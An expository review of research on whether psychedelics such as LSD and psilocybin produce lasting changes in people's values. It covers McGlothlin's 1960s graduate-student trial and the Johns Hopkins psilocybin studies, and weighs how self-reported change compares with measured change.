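# Do psychedelics change people's values for good? The evidence and the proposed mechanisms

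## What counts as a lasting change in values, and how studies measure it

Classic psychedelics are drugs such as LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and DMT, which alter perception, mood and the sense of self mainly by activating the brain's serotonin 2A receptors. Psilocybin comes from certain mushrooms, and DMT is the psychedelic ingredient of the South American brew ayahuasca. Native peoples of Central and South America have taken psychedelic plants and mushrooms in spiritual and healing ceremonies for thousands of years. Western psychiatrists began studying psilocybin after the Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann isolated it in 1957. Legal controls later stopped most of that research, which resumed in the mid-1990s.

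A dose of psilocybin begins to work after 20 to 30 minutes, is strongest in the first 90 to 120 minutes and has usually worn off after five or six hours, according to *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022). The effects of LSD last longer. In *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* (Schmid and Liechti, 2017), 16 healthy adults took 200 micrograms in a hospital ward, and a physician supervised them until the effects ended, up to 16 hours later.

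Many people say that other effects last much longer. A year or more after that single dose, 10 of the 14 volunteers who answered all the questions ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. *Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) retells a story from Hofmann's autobiography about a young businessman who thanked him for creating LSD. The man had been a thorough materialist, and now cared about art, philosophy and religious questions. Kähönen's review of recent studies lists milder changes of the same sort, including greater appreciation of nature, beauty, other people and spirituality, and less of financial success.

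If these reports are accurate, one day's drug experience can change people's values, which psychologists usually regard as fairly stable in adults. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* that greater self-acceptance and appreciation of life could matter in treating depression. Kähönen goes further and raises the possibility that psychedelics might make people morally better, which depends on the changes being real.

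### Values, traits, attitudes, beliefs and behaviour

Suppose a man takes psilocybin and says some months later that he cares more about nature. He may now rank the natural world higher among his priorities in life, or he may have become more curious in general, including about nature. He might also like the local nature reserve more than he did, have come to believe that plants are conscious, or have started walking to work through the park. Psychologists name and measure these changes separately, but the literature on psychedelics often mixes them up.

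The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of values. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. The theory divides ten values into four groups, with hedonism (pleasure for oneself) falling between two of them.

| Group | Values | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of people close by |
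| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control over people and resources; success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint; respect for inherited customs |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible. Values on opposite sides conflict; for example, pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz reports finding this arrangement in samples from 67 nations. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, also describe supporting experiments in which shifting one value moved neighbouring values in the same direction and opposing values in the other.

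The axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence matters most here, since nearly all the changes on Kähönen's list are toward self-transcendence. According to Schwartz's circle, if a drug moves someone toward universalism and benevolence, power and achievement should become less important to them at the same time. Values in Schwartz's sense form a ranking, so a person who cares more about everything afterward has not changed priorities. Schwartz therefore corrects the scores for how highly each person rates values in general.

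A personality trait is a tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, whatever the person values. The trait discussed most often in psychedelic research is openness, which covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas. It is easily confused with Schwartz's "openness to change", which is a group of values. Schwartz notes that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative, and that people who conform do not necessarily value conformity. A rise in openness after psilocybin would therefore be weak evidence that a person's values had changed.

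Attitudes are likes and dislikes of particular things, which for Hanel and colleagues can be as concrete as a mosquito or as broad as capitalism. A belief, as Wyer (2005) uses the term in *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, is a proposition that someone takes to be true, with more or less confidence. Schwartz calls values beliefs too, of an emotional kind, so the terms overlap. But someone can become convinced that all living things share one mind without changing their values, and still put career first.

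A person's behaviour is arguably what matters to everyone else, and values only partly predict it. Schwartz had 90 students fill in a values questionnaire and then choose how to split money with an unidentified member of their group. The cooperative choice cost the student the equivalent of 20 cents and gave the other person 80. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In every other combination, 35% to 43% did, so valuing benevolence made little difference unless the student also gave power a low rating. Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the whole path from values through attitudes to behaviour by observing what people did; researchers had relied on people's own reports.

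### Before-and-after scores and reported change

One way to measure a change in values is to give people the same questionnaire before the drug and again afterwards, and subtract the first score from the second. One of Schwartz's questionnaires suits this well. It has 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and respondents mark on a six-step scale how much each person is like them. The score for each value is the average over its portraits. Respondents don't have to think about values or about change.

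Researchers can also wait until afterwards and ask people how much they have changed. Schmid and Liechti did this with the Persisting Effects Questionnaire, in which participants rate about 140 possible changes that they attribute to the drug. Participants can't fill it in beforehand, so the researchers compared the ratings with zero, meaning no change. The Life Changes Inventory, which psychologists devised for people who had been close to death, works similarly. Respondents rate its 50 items from −2 ("strongly decreased") to +2 ("strongly increased").

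A person can answer honestly and still report a large change in values when a before-and-after comparison shows none. In an invented example, Maria answers three questions before taking psilocybin about how important it is to her to help the people around her, and gives 5, 5 and 6 out of 6. Three months later she gives 5, 6 and 5. Her average is 5.33 both times, so the before-and-after comparison shows no change. On the same day as the second set of answers, a researcher asks whether her concern for others has changed since the session, and she marks "strongly increased", the highest possible rating, on every item.

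In a trial at King's College London, sponsored by COMPASS Pathways, which makes a psilocybin drug, researchers randomly assigned 89 healthy adults to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or an inert placebo. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found that after 85 days, average reported change on the Life Changes Inventory was 0.49 and 0.47 in the two psilocybin groups, compared with 0.10 in the placebo group. Concern for others was among the items that had risen. But before-and-after scores for the five main personality traits, including openness, did not differ between the groups. Rucker and colleagues, reporting on the same volunteers, also found no difference in before-and-after scores for empathy, social responsibility or willingness to share with others. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch casts doubt on the inventory as a measure of change. However, the trial was small and could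 have missed a modest rise in empathy.

Schmid and Liechti found the same split with LSD. Their volunteers reported better attitudes to life and more altruism at one and twelve months, but their personality scores showed no relevant change.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Trauma researchers met this problem earlier, because many survivors say the ordeal made them grow. In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, Frazier and colleagues (2009) gave undergraduates the same questionnaires twice, two months apart, and identified the 122 who had gone through a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to the change in their scores. Students who reported growth had become more distressed on average, whereas measured growth was associated with less distress.

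Some retrospective questions do track measured change. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, followed 64 students through a semester, then had them rate how they had been functioning at the start. Change calculated from those ratings correlated with measured change, but scores on the standard growth inventory again did not. It seems to matter whether people must recall a former state or judge how much an event has improved them, and the psychedelic questionnaires require the latter.

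Memory is one obvious source of error, since few people keep a record of how much they cared about nature last spring. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory that people look at how they are now, apply their own ideas about whether such an event changes a person, and infer the past from that. Someone convinced that psilocybin transforms people would then tend to remember having been shallower. Mood also affects these judgments, because someone who feels well on the day of the follow-up may think they have improved in every way, although a good mood can raise an ordinary "after" score too.

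Before-and-after scores can mislead when people change the standard by which they rate themselves. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic and rates the same back pain at 3, because they can now imagine much worse pain. Similarly, after feeling overwhelming love for humanity for hours, a participant may judge their everyday kindness by a stricter standard and score lower even though they care more. George Howard's research group found a case like this in 1979, when people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to reduce dogmatism, but said in interviews that the course had helped.

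Howard's remedy was to have people re-rate their earlier selves at the end, so that they judged past and present by the same standard. But these new ratings depend on memory. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee surgery patients, notes that no valid method yet separates a shifted standard from faulty recall.

People may also want the experience to have been worth it. Some psychologists regard reported growth after trauma as a comforting illusion, and Frazier and colleagues found that people who reported it also tended to interpret events positively. *What makes a thriver?*, a study of growth after both bad and good events, argues that comfort cannot explain why people report growth after happy experiences too. That objection is fair, and it is relevant here because most volunteers describe their psychedelic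 sessions as good. Still, someone who has given up several days to a trial, or paid for a retreat, has reasons besides comfort to find it worthwhile.

Finally, the questionnaire may be too coarse. Schwartz's universalism combines care for all people with care for nature, and Hanel and colleagues note that environmental psychologists have had to separate the two. If only a person's concern for nature grew, the combined score would reflect only part of that growth. Benevolence scores also have little room to rise, because people in most countries already rate benevolence above every other value. Kähönen discusses a psilocybin study in which 13 cancer patients described having remembered what mattered to them. If they had valued those things all along, their importance ratings might not change, even if they lived quite differently afterwards.

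### Expectation, blinding and a test for lasting change

An expectancy effect is a change caused by what a person expects the drug to do rather than by the drug itself. Trials normally control for expectations by concealing who received the drug, but this is very hard with psychedelics. Functional unblinding occurs when participants or staff work out who received the drug because its effects are so obvious. In the King's trial, 70% of the volunteers given 25 mg of psilocybin reported visual hallucinations, compared with 7% of those given placebo. An active placebo is a comparison drug with noticeable effects of its own, which makes guessing harder. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest using another psychoactive drug or a very low dose of psilocybin.

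Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move closer to the average when researchers measure again. If people book a retreat when they feel most cut off from nature and from others, their scores for connectedness will probably rise afterwards whether or not they take a psychedelic there.

A mystical-type experience involves a sense of unity, sacredness and transcendence of time and space, and is often hard to put into words. It is one of the drug's effects, and researchers measure it with a questionnaire shortly after the session, usually to see whether the people with the strongest experiences later change the most.

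A lasting change in values should appear relative to a comparison group, on more than one kind of measure, and months after the drug. The comparison group controls for regression to the mean and for other events during those months, though it cannot remove expectancy effects when everyone has guessed their group. Using more than one kind of measure helps because each has different weaknesses. Faulty recall can inflate the change people report but does not affect a before-and-after score, and neither faulty recall nor a shift in the standard people rate themselves by can easily make someone give away more money. Waiting several months gives good moods time to fade. A study can fall short on any of these counts even if the change was real, so falling short leaves the question open.

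Schmid and Liechti waited long enough to test for lasting change, but all their volunteers had taken LSD by the time of the follow-up, so there was no comparison group. The King's trial had a placebo group and nearly three months of follow-up, but the change appeared only when the researchers asked participants how much they had changed.

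## The 1960s trial of LSD in graduate students

In the early 1960s William McGlothlin, a psychologist at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, thought LSD might help hostile governments talk to each other. He first drafted his essay on the idea, *A Chemistry for World Peace*, at RAND, and a journal published it in 1985, after his death. He argued that arms talks were failing because each side was too distrustful and dogmatic to take in what the other was saying, and people who had taken LSD often said it had made them more tolerant.

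In *Long-Lasting Effects of LSD on Certain Attitudes in Normals*, McGlothlin (1962) proposed an experiment to test whether LSD causes lasting changes in ordinary people as well as patients. He wanted to measure changes in attitudes, values and the ability to communicate, and above all in closed-mindedness, using scales of dogmatism, opinionation and ethnocentricity.

McGlothlin's existing evidence came mostly from questionnaires that people filled in after taking LSD. Of 74 people Keith Ditman and Max Hayman had questioned between six months and three and a half years after LSD, 47% reported a change in their sense of values and 40% said they were more tolerant. Among 194 people who had taken LSD with the Los Angeles psychiatrist Oscar Janiger, 48% reported changes in how they valued things like money, status and human relationships. McGlothlin was cautious about these answers because most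 of the respondents had volunteered for LSD, some may have told the investigators what they seemed to want to hear, and the strangeness of the experience could have led people to claim changes in parts of their lives that hadn't changed.

### The claims from Menlo Park

The boldest claims about values came from the International Foundation for Advanced Study in Menlo Park, California, where patients paid for a programme built around one large dose of LSD. Mogar (1965), in *Current Status and Future Trends in Psychedelic (LSD) Research*, reported that three days after the session people agreed more with statements about having a purpose in life and being at one with nature and humanity. They also attached less importance to possessions and social status, and were less dogmatic. The changes held or grew at later follow-ups, regardless of age, sex, religion or personality type. Mogar gave no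 figures, but thought it "safe to conclude" that most people's values changed quickly and stayed changed.

These studies compared patients before and after LSD, without a control group. *Personality Change Associated with Psychedelic (LSD) Therapy* (Mogar and Savage, 1964) described 70 patients who sorted cards bearing statements of values and beliefs before the session, three days after it and again at two months. However, the paper's results come from a different test, a long questionnaire used to diagnose psychological disorders. Scores improved most among the patients who were most disturbed at the start and least among those who were normal. LSD might have helped the sickest patients most, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

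Savage, Fadiman and colleagues (1966) then studied 77 patients in *The effects of psychedelic (LSD) therapy on values, personality, and behavior*. McWilliams and Tuttle (1973), reviewing the early research in *Long-Term Psychological Effects of LSD*, described the results as generally positive. By 1968 more than 600 people had been through the programme, and Mogar, in *Research in Psychedelic Drug Therapy*, still called control groups a luxury the foundation could not afford. He had also become less enthusiastic about the findings. The programme was attractive, the staff turned away about 40% of applicants, and both patients and therapists strongly expected success, so he found good results "neither surprising nor particularly interesting".

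### How the trial worked

Unlike the Menlo Park research, McGlothlin's own trial had control groups. He ran it with Marcella McGlothlin and the psychiatrist Sidney Cohen, and they published the results in 1967. *Long-Lasting Effects of LSD* (McGlothlin, 1969) reports the results in full.

The researchers recruited male graduate students for a paid experiment without saying what it was about. The 155 candidates learned only at an interview, in December 1964, that it involved drugs and that they might receive LSD. About 15% had never heard of LSD. Another 14% were enthusiastic and hoped for personal insight or some other lasting benefit, while most were merely curious and expected no lasting effects. Few later studies could expect to recruit volunteers with so few preconceptions about the drug.

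From the interviews, the researchers also identified 20 students who were keen to take LSD or had already tried it or peyote, a cactus containing mescaline, and 36 who were afraid of LSD. The keen students were easier to hypnotise, preferred ideas to practical matters and liked to leave their lives unplanned. 10% of them were married, compared with 50% of the fearful students, and none attended church, compared with 25%. A survey that simply compares LSD users with everyone else will therefore pick up differences that existed before anyone took the drug.

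To avoid this problem, the researchers excluded anyone who had used LSD or peyote, along with candidates who seemed psychologically vulnerable. Another 25 withdrew out of fear. The researchers formed three groups of 24, matched on what the students knew about hallucinogens, what they expected, whether they had smoked marijuana, how easily they could be hypnotised and two personality scores. One group took 200 micrograms of LSD, a full dose. The second took 20 mg of amphetamine, and the third took 25 micrograms of LSD. Each student took his group's drug and dose in three sessions, in a room with couches, flowers, an aquarium, art books and music. A psychologist prepared each student and sat with him, but nobody on the staff mentioned that the drug might change his personality or values.

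Neither the students nor the staff knew at first who had taken which drug, but the effects of 200 micrograms of LSD soon made it obvious. Students on this full dose spent about 80% of the day lying quietly on a couch, compared with about 40% for the others, who spent the rest of the day talking or reading. The low dose of LSD was meant as an active placebo, strong enough for students to notice that they had taken LSD and so to share the full-dose group's expectations. Mogar and Savage had recommended the same approach for future research. The low dose didn't work as intended, because students who took it noticed even fewer symptoms than the amphetamine group, and only about a quarter of the students in each control group thought they might have had LSD at any of their three sessions. McGlothlin concluded that a synthetic drug resembling marijuana would have been a better choice.

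Seven of the 24 students on the full dose had only one session. Three dropped out after frightening attacks of anxiety. Three more withdrew largely because other people, including their wives, talked them out of continuing, and the researchers removed one student who had developed grandiose and paranoid ideas. All seven still took the follow-up tests, and the researchers rightly kept them in the results. Leaving them out would have compared students who tolerated LSD well to an unselected control group. But keeping them in probably shrank any effect that depended on three doses.

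### Reported change and test scores

The students took a large battery of tests before the first session, two weeks after the third and at six months. After the last round, they answered a questionnaire about lasting changes they attributed to the drug. Of the 24 students in the full-dose group, 14 thought the drug had had a moderate or pronounced lasting effect on them, compared with three of the 46 remaining controls.

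The table pairs some of the changes they reported with the closest test for each. The two control groups had similar test scores, so the researchers pooled them. Net change is the average change in the full-dose group minus the average change in the pooled controls. The figure in brackets is t, the size of the net change divided by its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance. For a change in the predicted direction, a t above roughly 1.7 counted as statistically significant.

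| Change reported at six months | Full-dose LSD | Amphetamine | Low-dose LSD | Nearest test, with predicted direction | Net change at two weeks | Net change at six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tolerant of opposing views | 33% | 13% | 9% | Dogmatism (down) | −0.58 (0.23) | +3.98 (1.42) |
| Less materialistic | 29% | 4% | 0% | Sorting of aphorisms (up) | +5.89 (1.27) | +7.04 (1.29) |
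| More introspective or reflective | 46% | 22% | 0% | Preference for a contemplative life (up) | +2.78 (3.00) | +0.86 (0.83) |
| Less easily annoyed by frustrating situations | 38% | 9% | 0% | Constructive responses to frustration (up) | +0.26 (0.53) | +0.84 (1.79) |

The result for dogmatism must have disappointed McGlothlin most, given why he had wanted the trial. A third of the students on the full dose said they had become more tolerant of people who disagreed with them, but at six months the group's dogmatism had risen relative to the controls by a small amount that could have been due to chance.

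Of the measures in the battery, the preference for a contemplative life is the closest to a modern values questionnaire. It comes from Ways to Live, in which people rate descriptions of different ways of living. The researchers added up the ratings for ways built on receptivity, contemplation and humility, and reverse-scored those built on group action, practical progress and physical activity. The whole sample averaged about 19 points before the trial. Two weeks after the last session, students given the full dose had clearly shifted toward the contemplative side, but less than a third of that gain was left by six months.

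No test in the battery measured materialism on its own. In the aphorism test, students sorted 98 sayings by how meaningful they found them. They scored higher for favouring sayings about self-knowledge, mysticism and overcoming self-centredness, and lower for favouring practical and materialistic ones. The full-dose group scored higher at both follow-ups than at the start, but the students varied so much that the rise could easily have been due to chance.

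McGlothlin found the direction of the changes somewhat encouraging. If a set of self-ratings is counted as one test, all seven measures of personality, attitudes and values had moved in the predicted direction at two weeks, and five of the seven had at six months. If the seven were independent, all of them would move that way by chance only once in 128 trials, but five or more would do so almost one time in four. The tests also overlap, so agreement between them is less convincing. There may well have been a real shift soon after the drug, but the evidence that it lasted is much weaker.

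Some results at six months did favour LSD. The full-dose group scored significantly lower on a scale of defensiveness, which measures how much people claim virtues that hardly anyone has. Their responses to cartoons of frustrating situations had also become more constructive. But for both results the researchers used one-tailed tests, which only detect a change in the predicted direction. The frustration result would not have been significant on a stricter two-tailed test.

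The fall in defensiveness may itself have affected the dogmatism scores. Students who care less about looking good may admit to intolerant opinions they would once have denied, so their scores could rise even if they were no less tolerant than before. The data can't show whether this happened.

McGlothlin was most impressed by a physical measure. The researchers recorded how much each student's skin conductance rose, a sign of emotional arousal, as he heard loaded words such as "masturbate", repeated long strings of digits, listed names or did mental arithmetic. A student can't easily adjust this response to please an experimenter. At six months the full-dose group reacted less than the controls to all five kinds of stimulus, and significantly less to two. The full-dose group had happened to react more strongly than the others before taking anything, so the researchers compared them with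 the 24 controls who had also reacted most strongly at the start. This was a sensible way to handle regression to the mean, since both groups should then drift down, but it means the result depends on a control group that wasn't in the original plan. The result would also show only a calmer response to stress, not a change in values.

The change in the students' interest in music and art is harder to dismiss. In the full-dose group, 62% said they appreciated music more, compared with 9% on amphetamine and 4% on the low dose. The researchers also asked everyone to compare the nine months after their first session with the nine months before it, regardless of whether they thought the drug had made a difference. Of the full-dose group, 42% had bought more records, compared with 13% and 4% of the control groups, and 42% had gone to more musical events, compared with 9% of each control group.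 Half had spent more time in museums, but so had about a quarter of the controls. The control students had their sessions in the same room with music playing, so the setting alone does not explain the difference.

These are still the students' own accounts, and nobody checked whether they had bought the records. But buying a record is a more definite event than becoming tolerant, which leaves less room for wishful answers. The full-dose group did no better than the controls on tests of artistic judgement, so their enjoyment of art and music seems to have grown, rather than their judgement of it. That enjoyment is perhaps closer to a taste than to a value.

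### What a trial of this size could detect

The researchers called the differences exploratory and the changes in attitudes and values mostly quite small. They had given 22 tests, some with many subscales, and compared every score at two points in time. Even with only one score per test, that would make 44 comparisons, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance. The researchers conceded that their own count of significant results was not far from that. The strongest result among the value tests was the shift toward contemplation at two weeks, but across 44 independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one difference that large about one time in seven.

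The trial was too small to reliably detect modest changes, so its weak results at six months don't prove that nothing had changed. With 24 students on the full dose and 48 controls, it had a good chance (80%) of detecting only fairly large effects, of at least 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The average student on LSD had to change by well over half the typical spread in change scores among students. A shift half that size could matter a good deal in someone's life, but this trial would probably have missed it.

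The trial could rule out more on some tests than on others. Dividing each net change by its t gives the standard error, and true effects within about two standard errors of the net change fit the data reasonably well. For the contemplative preference at six months, that range runs from about −1.2 to +2.9 points. The gain at two weeks was 2.78, so by six months it could have disappeared or, just barely, persisted in full. For dogmatism the range runs from about −1.6 to +9.6, on a scale where the students averaged 69 before the trial, so a fall of more than a couple of points is unlikely. Unless candour distorted the scores, the trial therefore provides fairly good evidence against the large drop in dogmatism that McGlothlin had hoped for. It provides little evidence for or against a modest lasting move toward contemplation.

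McWilliams and Tuttle counted the trial among a handful of unusually well-planned studies in the early literature. It had matched controls, several kinds of measure, a six-month follow-up and volunteers who had not sought out LSD. But it did not rule out the effects of expectation, because the students on the full dose knew what they had taken and most of the controls believed they had taken something else. Expectation could easily lead a student to say that he had become less materialistic, but it is harder to see how it would calm his skin response six months later. The gap between reported change and test scores resembles the one in the King's trial of psilocybin.

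### The follow-up of earlier patients and volunteers

The questionnaire in the student trial asked only about changes that had resulted from the drug. A control student who had grown more tolerant during the year had no reason to report the change if he thought he had taken a mild stimulant. The low figures for the control groups may therefore understate how much those students felt they had changed.

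McGlothlin's next study, *LSD revisited* (McGlothlin and Arnold, 1971), traced 247 people who had received LSD from Los Angeles psychiatrists roughly ten years earlier, either in psychotherapy or as volunteers in experiments. Brecher (1972) gives the fullest account of their answers in *LSD today*, a chapter of a book on drugs for general readers. Most of the 247 still believed that LSD had done them good. They described themselves as more tolerant, less self-centred, less materialistic, and fonder of music, art and nature. Of the 97 who had taken LSD only in psychotherapy, 94% said they understood themselves and others better.

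But the researchers also put the same questions to a comparison group, which included patients who had been through psychotherapy without LSD. These people also said that over the years they had come to understand themselves and others better and had grown less anxious and more tolerant. According to Brecher, LSD users reported significantly more favourable change than their matched controls only in their appreciation of music and art, and this difference appeared only among patients who had gone on to take LSD outside therapy. Music and art were also where the students on the full dose had differed most from their controls. But people who seek out more LSD may have been more artistic to begin with, as the interviews with the students would suggest.

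The researchers also gave the 247 psychological tests and rating scales, which showed only minor differences from the controls. McGlothlin and Arnold found little evidence of measurable, lasting change in beliefs, values, attitudes or behaviour in the group as a whole. However, nobody had randomly assigned the participants to LSD or ordinary treatment, and many of the controls had been in psychotherapy, which can also change people. If LSD and therapy both made patients more tolerant, comparing the groups could hide the effect of either.

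## Psilocybin and openness: the Johns Hopkins result and later tests of it

Nearly forty years after McGlothlin's trial, researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore tested psilocybin and took more care to hide which drug volunteers were getting. In *Psilocybin can occasion mystical-type experiences having substantial and sustained personal meaning* (Griffiths, Richards and colleagues, 2006), 30 healthy volunteers had two sessions two months apart, one with a high dose of psilocybin (30 mg for a person weighing 70 kg) and one with methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. Half took psilocybin first. Six more people took methylphenidate twice and then psilocybin openly in a third session, so nobody could infer from an uneventful first session that the next would be psilocybin.

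After each session, the two monitors who had sat with the volunteer guessed which drug had been given. At least one of them was wrong in 23% of sessions, usually because they mistook methylphenidate for psilocybin. The blinding was therefore better than in the 1960s trial, but the more experienced monitor still guessed right in 83% of sessions, and the volunteers had more evidence than the monitors about which drug they had taken.

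The volunteers were also a less neutral group than McGlothlin's students. None had taken a hallucinogen before, but all took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half daily. Each spent eight hours with the monitors before the first session. Schmid and Liechti point out that the monitors said in these meetings that they expected psilocybin to increase personal awareness and insight.

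### What the volunteers and their friends noticed

Two months after psilocybin, 67% of the volunteers ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. On an early version of the Persisting Effects Questionnaire, their ratings for altruism and better relations with other people averaged 47% of the maximum, compared with 17% after methylphenidate (Ritalin). One dose of methylphenidate is unlikely to make people kinder two months later, so some of the 17% may have come from the preparation or from a day spent lying down with an eye mask and music. Half the volunteers had also taken psilocybin in the session before methylphenidate and may have found it hard to separate the effects of the two sessions.

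Two months after the first session, the 15 people who had started with psilocybin did not differ from the 15 who had started with methylphenidate on any of the five main personality traits, including openness. The methylphenidate group then took psilocybin, and their traits didn't change either. But with 15 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which would be a very large change in personality.

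The people who had started with psilocybin did score higher on one standard questionnaire, a spirituality scale that covers prayer, connectedness and a sense of unity in life. The researchers treated it as a lifetime measure, so some of the difference may only reflect that these people had now had a mystical-type experience.

Each volunteer also named three adults who saw them often, such as relatives, friends or colleagues. An interviewer phoned them before the first session and about two months after each session, and asked them to rate the volunteer from 1 to 10 on eleven qualities, including patience, anxiety, caring and compassion. The total rose by 2.4 points after psilocybin and did not change after methylphenidate. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a point per quality.

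This is still some of the better evidence from Hopkins, because other people rated the volunteers and there was a comparison drug. However, the volunteers were free to tell their raters about the experience, and someone who hears that a friend has just had one of the most meaningful days of their life may well start to see that friend as warmer. The published figure is also a total, so the whole gain could be in cheerfulness or calm, with none in compassion.

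### Five doses and a follow-up after a year

A second Hopkins trial, published in 2011, compared doses. Each of 18 volunteers had five sessions a month apart, four with psilocybin and one with placebo. Half took the psilocybin doses in rising order and half in falling order, and the researchers varied when the placebo came to disguise the sequence. They counted a volunteer as having had a full mystical-type experience if the volunteer scored at least 60% on each of six scales, including ones for positive mood and a sense of encountering ultimate reality.

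| Dose per 70 kg of body weight | Placebo | 5 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mystical-type experience | 0% | 6% | 11% | 44% | 56% |
| Reported altruism and social effects after one month (% of maximum) | 28 | 37 | 42 | 52 | 55 |
| Said well-being had risen moderately or very much | 39% | 56% | 72% | 83% | 89% |

Reported change rose with the dose, so general enthusiasm for the study cannot explain all of it. But people can feel how strong a dose is, and their expectations probably rise with it. More than a third of the volunteers said even the placebo session had clearly improved their well-being. Only four of the 18 had the placebo first, so many who reported this benefit may have been describing the effects of earlier psilocybin sessions.

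The order of the doses also mattered. People who worked up to the highest doses reported more lasting change from them than people who started with them, although both groups rated the drug's immediate effects about the same. Reported change therefore depends on something besides the dose and how strong it feels at the time.

Fourteen months after the last session, the volunteers' ratings of how much they had changed had not fallen. One wrote that they had stopped worrying about money, another that they were more generous with strangers, and a third that they spent more time in nature and with art. Kähönen lists these kinds of change in values. Friends' and relatives' ratings were 8.9 points above their starting level a month after the last session but only 5.4 points above it at 14 months. Every volunteer had taken every dose before both follow-ups, so neither figure has a comparison group.

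The first trial had the same limitation at its 14-month follow-up. Volunteers still said the session had changed their attitudes and behaviour for the better, but their scores for personality, quality of life, mature faith and spiritual well-being had not changed significantly since screening.

### The rise in openness

The best-known finding about psychedelics and personality comes from a later analysis of data from these volunteers. Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by psilocybin lead to increases in the personality domain of openness*, pooled the personality scores of just over 50 people from the two trials. The volunteers filled in a questionnaire of about 240 items at screening, one or two months after their sessions, and about 14 months after the last session. Openness rose after the high dose. In the nearly 60% of volunteers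 who had a full mystical-type experience, it was still above its starting level more than a year later.

MacLean and colleagues described the rise in openness as larger than the changes healthy adults usually show over decades. Psychologists had thought that the main personality traits hardly change after age 30, so a lasting shift after one day attracted a lot of attention.

*Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality*, which reports two placebo-controlled trials, notes two weaknesses in the pooled analysis. The first Hopkins trial alone had found no significant effect on openness, and it gave one high dose while the second gave a series of doses. A more serious problem is that the lasting result depends on dividing participants by the experience they had.

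Random assignment works because people who are about to become more open anyway, such as those starting a degree or leaving a marriage, will end up in the drug and comparison groups in roughly equal numbers. But whether someone has a mystical-type experience after taking psilocybin depends partly on the person, and whatever makes the experience more likely may also make a rise in openness more likely.

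Suppose psilocybin has no effect on openness, and 20 people take it. Ten are in an exploratory phase of life and will gain 4 points over the next year whatever happens. The other ten are settling down and will lose 4. The average change is zero, and a placebo group would show the same. Now suppose the explorers find it easier to let go during the session, so eight of them have a mystical-type experience, compared with two of the settlers. The ten people who had the experience will gain 2.4 points on average and the ten who did not will lose 2.4, so the experience will seem to have made people more open.

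A placebo group can't fix this, because nobody can tell which of its members would have had a mystical-type experience on psilocybin.

Researchers disagree about whether openness makes these experiences more likely. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, based on a trial at a mindfulness retreat, found that the drug mattered most, but that openness and optimism also contributed to feelings of unity and mystical-type experience. *Predicting the Intensity of Psychedelic-Induced Mystical and Challenging Experience* contrasts this with MacLean's data, in which the correlation between openness at screening and mystical-type experience was only 0.12, easily small enough to be due to chance.

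With about 50 people, however, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so MacLean's data don't rule out a moderate link. Even if the two groups had started out equally open, they could still have differed in where their lives were heading or in how readily they gave high ratings. Someone who discovers during the session that they like strong statements about unity and sacredness may also agree more strongly with the statements on the next personality questionnaire.

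The rise in openness may still have been a real effect of psilocybin. Higher doses cause more mystical-type experiences, and the people who have them may be those on whom the drug acts most strongly. If so, psilocybin could raise openness most in these people, whether or not the experience itself causes the change. The pooled data fit this explanation and the life-phase explanation about equally well.

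### Later trials, and a comparison with an antidepressant

Later trials have given mixed results. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* describes a study with no placebo group in which healthy volunteers scored higher on openness six months after taking psilocybin. The same researchers then ran a placebo-controlled trial and found no significant effect on openness after one month. Only conscientiousness, the trait covering self-discipline and organisation, rose. The King's trial also found no effect on openness.

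Openness did rise in patients with depression that other treatments had failed to help. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, Erritzoe and colleagues (2018) followed about 20 such patients for three months after two doses of psilocybin. Extraversion also rose, while neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, low or unstable, fell.

No measure of peak experience was associated with the change in patients' openness. If MacLean was right about the role of mystical-type experience, the patients with the strongest experiences should have gained the most openness. Patients who reported more insight during the session did become less neurotic (a correlation of −0.47) and more extraverted (0.54). This was one of the few direct tests of MacLean's finding, and it did not support it. However, the group was so small that only correlations above about 0.45 would count as significant,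 so the study could have missed a moderate link.

That study had no control group, and recovery from depression could explain much of the change. People with depression often lose interest in music, ideas and new places, and openness questionnaires measure interest in those things. A fair test would compare psilocybin with another treatment that relieves depression.

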